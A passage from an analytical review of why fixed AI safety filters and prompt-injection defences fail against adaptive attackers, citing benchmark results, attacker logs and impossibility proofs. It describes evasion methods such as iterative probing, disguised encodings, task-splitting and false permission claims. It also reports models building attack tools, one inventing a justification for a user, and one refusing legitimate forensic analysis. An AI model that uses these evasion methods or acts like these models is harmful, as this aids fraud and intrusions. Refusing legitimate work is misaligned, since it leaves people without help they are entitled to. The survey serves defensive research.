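An adaptive attacker can do damage much faster than drift. Drift changes prompts whether or not the changes lower a particular filter's score, but someone probing that filter can keep only the changes that do. The time this takes depends on how many attempts the attacker needs, not on how quickly jailbreak styles change on Reddit. An adaptive attacker also makes self-training risky. If the filter lets a jailbreak through, the next round of training treats it as harmless, so a patient attacker might be able to teach the filter to accept a new style.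 Piet and colleagues did not test this.

Operators can sometimes detect a change in attacks by monitoring the filter's scores, but attacks designed to fool the filter may be harder to detect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted real jailbreaks into a stream of inputs. Across 20 runs with two classifiers, their monitor detected the change 17 times, after 33 steps on average. Because the researchers chose when the attacks began, the test is only weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect gradual change. They also tried a small set of attacks designed to fool one classifier. It scored most of them about 0.01, indistinguishable from harmless text, so a monitor that relied only on those scores would not have detected a change.

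An alarm should ideally distinguish a new attack method from a shift in the popularity of old ones, which the filter may already handle well. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare recent prompts with each known method separately and raise an alarm only if none fits. One version uses the last ten prompts and requires three suspicious results in a row. It detected 45.8% of new sources, while a version that used the whole history detected 64.8%. Adding either version to an existing defence flagged another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Both versions need a stream of only attack prompts, so an operator would first have to separate these from millions of ordinary messages.

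### Attacks of an unfamiliar kind

The jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' data set were mostly variations on familiar techniques. A filter can lose far more accuracy when a technique is missing from its training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter with 8 billion parameters, on 100 plainly worded harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each. They chose disguises they believed were absent from the filter's training.

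| Form of the prompt | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Plain wording | 72% |
| Inside a template | 50% |
| Inside program code | 20% |
| Encoded | 12% |

The attacks were static, since Yang and colleagues did not adjust any prompt after seeing the filter's response. All three disguises were already public, so the results show a gap in the filter's training data rather than a decline in its accuracy over time. Yang and colleagues also did not measure here whether a model would decode and answer the requests that got through.

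Piet and colleagues' retrained detector showed the same weakness when they tested it on two kinds of automated attack absent from the data set. Among the prompts that drew harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other, although it had missed almost none of the human-written jailbreaks. Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels cannot help much with attacks that it labels harmless. The separate monitor caught 51% and 79%.

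Some filters generalise better. *Conf-Guard* (2026) presents a method for detecting jailbreaks spread over several messages, which was calibrated on ten attack strategies and tested on three others. The method remained fairly accurate, although its statistical guarantee sometimes failed. How much accuracy a filter loses probably depends on how closely a new attack resembles those used to develop it. If so, a fixed filter may lose accuracy slowly for months, then suddenly lose most of it against one new technique.

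A filter can learn to catch a new jailbreak technique quickly once it has examples. Yang and colleagues built a small filter called AdaptiveGuard and updated it one example at a time. It typically reached its best performance against a new attack after two examples, compared with four for LlamaGuard. The slowest cases took 38 and 44 examples.

Finding the right examples is harder. AdaptiveGuard flags any prompt that looks unlike its training data. Yang and colleagues report that it caught 95.5% of the disguised attacks and that 96.8% of its flags were correct. But about half the prompts in that test were disguised attacks, so these figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the plainly worded prompts. At that rate, 10 million exchanges a day would produce about 350,000 false alarms. The filter that Ming and colleagues describe relies on a security team to confirm new attacks before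 it updates.

### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of prompt logs and other files left behind by people using AI for fraud, break-ins and security research of doubtful legality. Most users simply claimed that they had permission, for example because they owned the equipment, and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks, though research on jailbreaks tends to concentrate on clever methods.

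One user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages resembled phishing. The user replied that the recipients were former customers of the same business. The model had no evidence of this, but it withdrew its objection and invented an explanation for file names that contradicted the claim. Another user, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, said he was testing the defences of his home network. The model built a tool for flooding websites with traffic and began to object only after delivering the basic functions.

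Several users also split a job across sessions so that no single request looked dangerous, and one group built a toolkit that divided entire break-ins among more than a dozen AI agents in this way. Talos found little or no sign that any model resisted. In other cases, models refused or asked for written authorisation. After repeated refusals, one user switched to a model without safeguards, which did the work.

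These users had little need to adapt, because an ordinary sentence was enough. They might rephrase or repeat a claim, but few had reason to search for an unusual input. The third premise describes what attackers can do, but these logs suggest that many will not do it until a defence forces them to.

The failures in the logs are not examples of the snapshot problem either, because claims of permission are an old technique and newer training data would not reveal whether a particular claim is true. A filter that ignored all such claims would obstruct security engineers whose claims are true. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a breach in July 2026 in which the main cloud model used by the AI company Hugging Face refused to analyse forensic data, delaying the company's response.

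The logs are a poor sample of attackers in general. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had exposed the files online by accident, so the logs probably overrepresent careless people. Talos gives no overall success rate and does not separate failures of trained refusals from failures of filters. Its cases mostly involve computer security and fraud, where legitimate and criminal requests overlap heavily. Claiming to have permission may work much less well for someone asking about biological weapons.

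Other evidence on whether real attackers adapt is mixed. In January 2025, Google reported on how state-backed hackers used its Gemini chatbot. Computer Weekly describes a "handful" of low-effort attempts with jailbreaks copied from public sources, and TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* notes that the hackers failed to find new techniques. A filter trained on publicly shared prompts could plausibly have stopped attempts like these. By contrast, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico*, from the security company Oasis Security, describes attackers who changed their approach as they went. Logs from their campaign against Mexican government bodies contained jailbreak attempts and repeated revisions of prompts, and the attackers collected about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data.

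How much an attacker needs to adapt depends on how strong the defence is and whether they can get help elsewhere. Someone who can get the same help by claiming to have permission, or from a model without safeguards, has little reason to spend days probing a strong filter. The people most likely to do so want help that only the most capable models can provide and that the models' developers tightly restrict.

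## Why filters pass fixed tests and fail adaptive ones

Developers usually test a filter on a fixed collection of attacks, many of which other people wrote to beat other systems. Image recognition researchers learned between 2017 and 2020 how misleading such tests can be, but many then made the same mistake with language models.

### The precedent in image recognition

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify it. With images, the change can be too small for a person to notice. By 2017, several research groups had built detectors for such images, and these detectors did much the same job as today's safety filters. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten of them and evaded them all.

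Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors, varying how much the attacker knew. Six did significantly worse than their developers believed even when the attacker didn't know a detector was there. When the attacker knew everything about the detector, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only with simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time and had to alter the images only about 10% more than before.

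The original tests had missed this because they were too easy. Carlini and Wagner recommended five practices for testing a detector, including using strong attacks, trying an attacker who knows about the detector, and testing on harder images. Most of the original papers had followed none of them. Even a test with an informed attacker can make a detector look stronger than it is if the tester gives up early. The strongest of the ten detectors caught 60% of the altered images in the first tailored attack, but a second attack evaded it 98% of the time.

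*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested combinations of weak detectors and found them not much harder to evade than the individual detectors.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a subtler fault in nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed each would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of it. The standard attack at the time calculated which small changes to an image would most increase the model's error, made them, and repeated the process. Seven of the defences disrupted that calculation, for example by adding randomness, so the attack stalled. Images that would fool the model still existed, but the attack could not find them. Athalye and colleagues searched in other ways and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. One of the remaining two defences trained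 the model on fresh adversarial examples throughout, and that model still classified 47% of the altered images correctly.

Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one way past a defense, so a defender has to show that none exists. One successful attack is therefore enough to show that the defense can be beaten, but a failed attack may only mean that the tester chose the wrong one.

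*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that developers tested almost no new defences against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, and most were no better than having no defence. Developers had commonly reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the developers had tried, but tailored each one to its target, and no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

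Language models are harder to test than image classifiers. Rando and colleagues explain that image researchers could limit the attacker to small changes, measure success exactly, and rely on programs that found damaging inputs better than people could. With language models, a jailbreak can be any text, harm has no exact definition, and skilled people still find attacks that programs miss. Developers therefore have no standard attack strong enough to show whether a filter is secure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues report in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many developers instead reuse old collections of prompts or run a generic automated attack with a small budget.

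### Prompt injection defences since 2022

The earliest defences against prompt injection were extra instructions. Around the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, developers found that adding a line to the prompt could sometimes stop a model from leaking information, but attackers soon learned to write instructions that cancelled it. Later versions were more elaborate. Spotlighting marks text from outside sources and instructs the model to treat it as data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text so that the model still follows it. Both still rely on the model to follow the right instruction.

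Other developers trained the model itself to ignore injections. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, for example, fine-tune a model on examples of attacks so that it learns to keep its instructions separate from the material it reads.

Stand-alone detectors screen the text that a model will read and leave the model itself unchanged. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. Google offers a proprietary detector, Model Armor.

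Hidden checks look for signs that the outside text has taken control of the model. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the text, and flags the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs an AI agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action again, the outside text probably caused it.

Detectors and hidden checks are safety filters, while the other two approaches change the prompt or the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* that all four share a weakness. Each depends on whether the outside text looks or behaves like a known injection, when it should depend on whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. An attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever the defence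 examines. Some newer systems avoid the problem by restricting what the agent can do, regardless of what it reads.

Two studies from the first half of 2025 measured how well attacks work when tailored to a defence. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) compares adapted and unadapted attacks against the same defences on Gemini 2.0. Against spotlighting, one automated attack succeeded 18.0% of the time before it was adapted and 82.4% afterwards. A second rose from 13.0% to 64.8%, and a third rose only from 75.2% to 82.2%. All three adapted attacks used fewer queries than the originals (the first used 3,640 instead of 31,720), so extra attempts cannot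 explain the increase.

### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The most extensive comparison is by Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It came out in October 2025 and appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. They tested 12 defences: three based on prompts, three on training, four detectors and two hidden checks. Most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

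They deliberately gave the attacker generous resources. Depending on the defence, the attacker might see the model's internals, its output scores or only its final output. Against the four detectors, an automated search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and received the detector's decision and confidence score after each one.

The scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office tasks, such as handling email and calendars, while an attacker controls some of the text it reads. The table below gives results for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template supplied with the benchmark. The attack success rate is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. A scenario counted as a success for the search if the search succeeded at least once. The query column gives the median number of queries the search took to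 first succeed, excluding scenarios where it failed. The last column gives the share of the benchmark's ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Queries needed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
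| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

The search therefore succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard is the clearest example of a filter that passes a fixed test and fails an adaptive one. PromptGuard and Model Armor had barely reduced the success of even the fixed attack. PIGuard made attacks harder, more than tripling the median number of queries, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place.

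The fixed test was even less informative when the agent used GPT-5 Mini. The template never worked on that model, even without a filter, so any filter would have scored perfectly. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no filter, 75% with PromptGuard and 49% with PIGuard.

The other kinds of defence did no better. On AgentDojo, attacks against MetaSecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from the 2% its developers had reported. MELON was designed on the assumption that the attacker does not know about its second run. On one model, the search succeeded against it 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

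Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it responded to their text, but the organisers did not tell them which defences were in place. The contest shared 29 scenarios with the automated search. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined efforts of many people with a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

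The contest also shows that a filter's measured performance depends heavily on whether researchers count attempts or goals. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without MELON, compared with 0.4% with it. Even so, participants produced 69 successful injections against MELON across the contest. In another scenario, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, submissions succeeded more often with PromptGuard (23.8%) than without it (9.3%). The contest rewarded shorter attacks, so participants who had found one that worked had reason to keep submitting variations of it. That probably explains the higher rate, rather than any help from the filter.

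Many of the successful injections resembled ordinary workplace notes, and Nasr and colleagues say the detectors could not have caught them without blocking many more harmless texts. Stacking several detectors did not stop the attacks either. The researchers still consider detectors useful as one part of a defence, because detectors are easy to install and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

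### Where the gap comes from

Studies in 2026 found the same gap. In June, He and colleagues compared seven defences on two small open models. For each defence, they took the success rates of the strongest fixed attack and the strongest of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one.

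Part of that increase may come from how they chose the test cases. They ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive attacks, which take much more computation, on only 40. They picked those 40 from cases where the model was vulnerable, so the adaptive attacks may have had easier targets.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran a fixed test and an adaptive test on the same 300 harmful requests. The fixed test used one prompt per request, while the adaptive attacker had up to ten attempts at each. Across two models and several defences, the attacker's success rate was 8 to 40 percentage points higher in the adaptive test. Their own defence adds warnings to the prompt and has the model reread its answer before releasing it. Against this defence, the success rate rose from 9.7%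 to 45.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 4.0% to 11.7% on Llama-3.1-8B.

An earlier version of that defence used a classifier to decide which requests needed protection. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

They also tested whether the attacker was learning from the model's answers or just benefiting from extra attempts. On a sample of 100 requests to Qwen, they hid the answers and told the attacker only that each attempt had failed. The table shows how many requests the attacker succeeded on.

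| Defence | Fixed prompt | Ten attempts, answers hidden | Ten attempts, answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the rise came without the answers, and the small further gain from reading them could be due to chance. This seems to conflict with Jain and colleagues' experiment, in which attackers without any history never won. But those attackers could not see their own earlier attempts either, while Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker worked within a single conversation, where it could see its earlier attempts and tell that they had all failed. That may have been enough to make it try something different. The targets also differed. A small open model may fail against almost any new wording, while a stronger one may fail only when the attacker finds a specific weakness. For models like Qwen2.5-7B, hiding the reason for a refusal would probably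 not help much.

A fixed test can also rank defences wrongly. On Llama, attackers succeeded on 8.0% of requests against a reminder to behave safely and on 7.0% against spotlighting, a difference too small to matter. With ten attempts, the rates were 16.3% and 31.3%. An operator who chose spotlighting based on the fixed test would have picked the defence that attackers beat about twice as often when given ten attempts.

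Such errors occur partly because attacks often work only on the system they were written for. When Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defence, only 7% worked. A fixed collection consists largely of attacks that beat some other system, so a filter can score well on it without being hard to beat.

A low score on a fixed test may also have little to do with the filter. *AutoDojo* (2026) calls such scores "cheaply earned". Its fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, which left almost nothing for a filter to improve. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that attacks using encodings and templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts, in runs of 50,000. The study concludes that disguising a request this way is no longer a viable attack on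 the strongest models, although 0.2% of 50,000 is still 100 successes. It found adaptive attacks far more effective. The attacks that still worked changed how the request was framed rather than how it was encoded, which makes them harder to catch with a filter that looks at surface features.

Adaptive tests have their own biases. Researchers often use another model to judge whether an attack worked, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how the judge's mistakes accumulate. The chance of at least one false success grows with the number of attempts, just as an attacker's chance of success grows with blind retries. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of a false success is about 10% over ten failed attempts and 63% over a hundred.

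Bayoumi and colleagues say their judge's errors do not affect comparisons, because the same judge scored every test. But the adaptive attacker had up to ten chances to benefit from an error, while the fixed test had one. The effect was probably small on Llama, where the layered defence's rate rose by only 7.7 points in total. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by checking their successful attacks by hand.

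The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the rate for known attacks. *AutoDojo* requires its adaptive attacks to differ from the known ones they start from, and against some weak defences the known ones worked better. A fixed test can also mislead when nobody is adapting to the filter, because ordinary inputs differ from the test set. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) treats this as a separate problem that needs its own test.

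### Filters that pass adaptive tests

Some developers report defences that still work against adaptive attackers. *SelfGrader* (2026) presents a jailbreak detector whose performance stayed stable against several attacks that adjusted to the filter's feedback. In one of those tests, 93% of attacks got past PromptGuard. He et al. trained a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request, and none of their six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time.

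These results are stronger evidence than a good score on a fixed test, but the developers ran the tests themselves. Nearly all the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own developers. Outside attackers have more reason to keep looking for a weakness, so surviving their attacks would be better evidence.

*RAISED* (2026) presents a defence against prompt injection and, with unusual caution, claims only that it works against fixed attacks. Its developers also tried an automated adaptive attack, which failed. They did not count the failure as evidence of robustness, because the attack had received no useful feedback from which to improve.

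Benchmarks are beginning to include adaptive attackers. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), for example, starts with an injection already on a web page and has a program revise the injection whenever it fails. This improves on a fixed list of attacks, but a standard attacking program could become another fixed test if developers tune their defences to beat it. For this reason, Nasr and colleagues warn against using their automated attacks as a target and recommend that developers also have people attack the defence.

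### How much the adaptive results prove

The adaptive studies strongly support two of the five premises: some harmful inputs pass the filter, and attackers who can keep trying will find them. They give much less evidence for the fourth premise, that finding such an input is worth the attacker's effort. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

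The attackers in these tests also had advantages that most real ones lack. Few commercial filters show users a confidence score, and the attackers could make up to 800 queries without being banned. But they usually needed far fewer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median against each of the four detectors was below 50 queries, few enough for a patient person to try by hand. The detectors were mostly small classifiers that anyone can download, and the layered filters that AI companies use against weapons misuse may be much harder to beat.

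An adaptive success rate also does not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use, because many people who want to misuse a model only copy a published jailbreak. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026) tested ten published jailbreak methods against seven language models, with six filters checking the requests and answers. Nearly every method could be detected by at least one filter. Most earlier studies tested the methods on models without a filter, so they probably overstated how well the methods work in practice.

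Without a filter, nine of the attack methods succeeded against Mistral-7B on between 42% and 99% of harmful requests. When Xin and colleagues used LlamaGuard to check both the request and the answer, it missed between 0% and 26% of the exchanges. Some of the missed exchanges contained no harmful answer, so the share of successful attacks may have been even lower.

Attacks that were better at avoiding the filter were often less effective against the model. The two methods that got past LlamaGuard most often, at 26% and 20%, succeeded on only 67% and 42% of requests without a filter. Without a filter, four other methods succeeded on more than 90% of requests, but LlamaGuard missed at most 13% of their attempts. An attacker has to get past both the model and the filter at once, and wording that works on one may fail on the other.

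A filter may also have a high detection rate because it blocks too much. The version of PromptGuard that Xin and colleagues tested caught nearly all the attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in their comparison. Operators also have to choose a filter before an attack arrives, so they may not be using one that would catch it.

Xin and colleagues then adapted one of the automated attacks to the filter. The original version stopped as soon as the model complied, while the adapted version continued until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation filter. With the filter in place, the original succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted version 88.3%. Without the filter, the original succeeded 97.6% of the time.

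They conclude that filters make an attack meaningfully harder even when the attacker adapts, but the measured effect was modest. The adapted attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds of revision instead of 2.0, and the filter reduced its success by about 9 points. If most of an operator's attackers copy published jailbreaks, the 28.4% figure is a better guide to how the filter will perform. For attackers who revise their prompts until one passes, 88.3% is the better guide, although it comes from a single attack on one small model with a general-purpose filter.

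## Whether any fixed filter could be enough

Adaptive tests show that particular filters fail, but not whether a better fixed filter could succeed. The second premise, that some harmful inputs pass the filter, is false for a filter that blocks everything, but such a filter also blocks ordinary inputs. The question is therefore whether a fixed filter can stop every harmful input and still let ordinary ones through. Theorists have studied this question with game theory, which models how attackers respond to a filter, and with proofs that certain filters cannot exist.

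### The defender moves first

An operator who deploys a fixed filter commits to a decision rule, and attackers then choose their inputs in response. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which the operator leads and the attacker follows. Suppose that *L*(*f*, *a*) is the harm that gets through when the operator uses filter *f* and attackers use attack *a*, and that attackers want as much harm as possible. Then

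max over *a* of min over *f* of *L*(*f*, *a*) ≤ min over *f* of max over *a* of *L*(*f*, *a*)

The harm is at least as great when attackers pick the attack after seeing the filter as when the operator picks the filter after seeing the attack. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) points out that the harm is equal in the two cases only if the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices that neither player would want to change alone. Otherwise, each side does strictly better by choosing second.

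The same paper shows that a decision-maker can produce either order by changing how often it updates its rule. A filter that stays the same for months while attackers try something new every hour puts its operator in the weaker position. This reasoning assumes a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. But real attackers usually want money or information rather than to harm the operator as much as possible, and when the game is not zero-sum, both sides can sometimes prefer the same order.

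### Spam filtering as a game

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, modelled spam filtering as a game with penalties for both sides. Their naive Bayes filter added up each word's evidence for or against a message being spam. The spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through and lost 1 point for each word added or replaced, so a disguise was worth using only if it needed no more than about 20 changes. They then built a second filter that accounted for the disguise by working out which original messages the spammer might have started from. They tested both filters on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones.

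| Spammer's disguise | Missed by the ordinary filter | Missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The anticipating filter undid the damage from added words and much of the damage from synonyms. But the model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows exactly how the ordinary filter works, which Lowd and Meek called unrealistic. It also assumes that the spammer doesn't know the operator has replaced that filter. The new filter depends heavily on this last assumption, because its formula would pass a plain spam message that was worth disguising, on the premise that no spammer would send one.

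Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter keep responding to each other. When the spammer could only add words, the game never settled, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammer added words typical of legitimate mail until the filter stopped treating them as signs of legitimate mail, then switched to others. After the spammer dropped the first words, the filter began treating them as signs of legitimate mail again, so the spammer went back to them.

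Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, looked for the best filter for an operator who has to commit first. Earlier work had assumed that both sides choose at the same time, which gives no guarantee if attackers can probe the filter before choosing. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the operator chooses the filter's weights *w* to minimise

*C*(*w*, *D*(*w*))

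where *D*(*w*) is the set of messages that senders would choose after seeing *w*, and *C* is the operator's resulting cost. Senders also pay a cost, which grows as a message moves further from its original form. If several responses are equally good for the senders, the operator plans for the one that does the most damage.

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on small samples of the oldest messages in four email collections and tested them on later mail, which they divided into 20 periods per collection. This gave 80 comparisons between any two methods. Their most successful filter did significantly better than ordinary logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier, in 57 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. Compared with a filter designed for simultaneous moves, it did better in 16 and worse in 14. Anticipating an opponent helped a great deal, but modelling the order of moves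 added little. However, the spammers who wrote this mail had never seen any of these filters, so the test measured how well the filters withstood drift, which lasted for years in three of the collections, rather than probing.

### When randomness helps

If attackers have an advantage because they can predict a fixed filter, the operator could make it less predictable. Suppose a filter can target only one of two disguises at a time, catching 90% of attacks that use that disguise and 10% of attacks that use the other. If it always targets the same disguise and attackers know which, they use the other and the filter catches 10% of attacks. If it picks a disguise at random for each input, with equal probability, it catches 50% whichever disguise attackers use. Picking one disguise more often would lower the catch rate, because attackers would switch to the other.

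But attackers can usually try more than once. If they get three tries without penalty against the randomised filter, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The table compares this with the chance for a filter that keeps the same choice, assuming that the filter's errors on different tries are independent.

| Filter's choice of disguise | Caught on a single try | Attacker gets through within three tries |
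|---|---|---|
| Fixed and known | 10% | 99.9% |
| Fixed but secret | 50% | 95.5% |
| Random for each input | 50% | 87.5% |

Keeping a fixed choice secret protects the filter for about one try, because an attacker who fails with one disguise can switch to the other. Choosing again each time prevents attackers from learning from a failed try, but they can still retry.

Randomising is much more useful if attackers lose something when an attempt fails. Suppose an attacker gains *g* from a success and loses *c* from a failure, perhaps because the operator closes the account. An attempt against the fixed, known filter is worth 0.9*g* − 0.1*c* on average, so attacking is worthwhile unless *c* is more than nine times *g*. An attempt against the randomised filter is worth 0.5*g* − 0.5*c* on average, so attacking stops being worthwhile once *c* exceeds *g*. If there is no penalty for failure, attackers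 should keep trying against either filter.

Randomness can also make a filter weaker. A deterministic filter that blocks a text will block it every time, but a randomised filter that blocks it 99% of the time will let it through about once in a hundred tries. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) show in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that randomised defences can be less secure than their deterministic versions. They recommend avoiding randomness where possible in defences meant to withstand attackers with full knowledge, partly because it makes them harder to test.

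### Judging text by its meaning

In these games, an operator can recover some of a filter's lost effectiveness by updating it more often. Other researchers have argued that some limits would remain even with daily retraining. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three such arguments about filters that judge a text by its meaning rather than its form.

The first concerns computer programs. Under Rice's theorem, a result from 1953, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. For example, a program might do something harmful only after a long calculation finishes, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary calculation will finish. So no filter can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. The theorem assumes unlimited memory and programs of any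 length, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that it does not strictly apply to real computers.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce any finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden text and no permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts the policy forbids. If there is no such algorithm, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts. But if outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many are forbidden, so a perfect filter exists in principle. For policies that no algorithm can decide, no general method can construct that filter from the length limit, although someone might still find it in a particular case.

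A filter can make infinitely many errors without causing trouble in practice, because the errors could all involve texts that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of outputs and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that rate. A theorem that a filter must make infinitely many errors therefore gives no estimate of how many harmful exchanges a real filter will miss.

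A low average error gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs. Suppose a fraction α of uses come from attackers, who get harmful output past the filter with probability σ and cause at least λ of harm each time they succeed. The expected harm per use is then at least ασλ. If 1 use in 100,000 comes from an attacker who succeeds half the time, the expected harm is at least λ/200,000 per use, however accurate the filter is on everything else.

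Glukhov and colleagues' second argument applies to outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite an answer in any reversible way the user requests, that the user may know how to reverse the rewriting, and that the filter has no information about which rewriting the user chose. It also counts a text as forbidden if its reader can turn it back into something forbidden. Under these assumptions, any text could be a disguised version of a forbidden one, so a consistent filter has to forbid everything or nothing.

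This standard is so demanding that it would forbid a weather report because two people might have agreed that it stood for something else. An operator would probably be satisfied with a filter that recognised which texts were likely to be disguises. The proof also covers only filters that check the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues say it would not apply to a filter that also checks the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

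The third argument is that a user can ask for several harmless pieces in separate sessions, without disguising any request, and combine them into something harmful. Many malicious programs, for instance, are made of functions that have ordinary uses. A filter that judges each exchange alone could classify every piece correctly and still not prevent the harm. Some of the people in Cisco Talos's logs worked this way.

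To extract a text in pieces, the user has to know which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. This limits what an attacker can gain, since someone who could assemble a text from single letters would already know it. In the most extreme version of their argument, Glukhov and colleagues claim that an output filter can rule out such leaks only by allowing the same single answer to every request. That version assumes that the model follows complicated instructions perfectly and that requests are barely filtered.

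### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove a different kind of limit, which comes from the filter having less computing power than the model. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set number of steps to solve, one after another, so that extra processors don't help. Cryptographers have several candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
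- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's developers can send the model prompts and see its answers, but the filter has no access to the model's weights when in use.
- Harmless prompts are highly varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.

Under these assumptions, some model has a set of harmful prompts that no such filter can reliably distinguish from harmless ones. The attacker can produce these prompts quickly, and the model has enough time to recover their hidden meaning and act on it. Retraining the filter would not help, because the theorem covers every filter fast enough to meet the second assumption.

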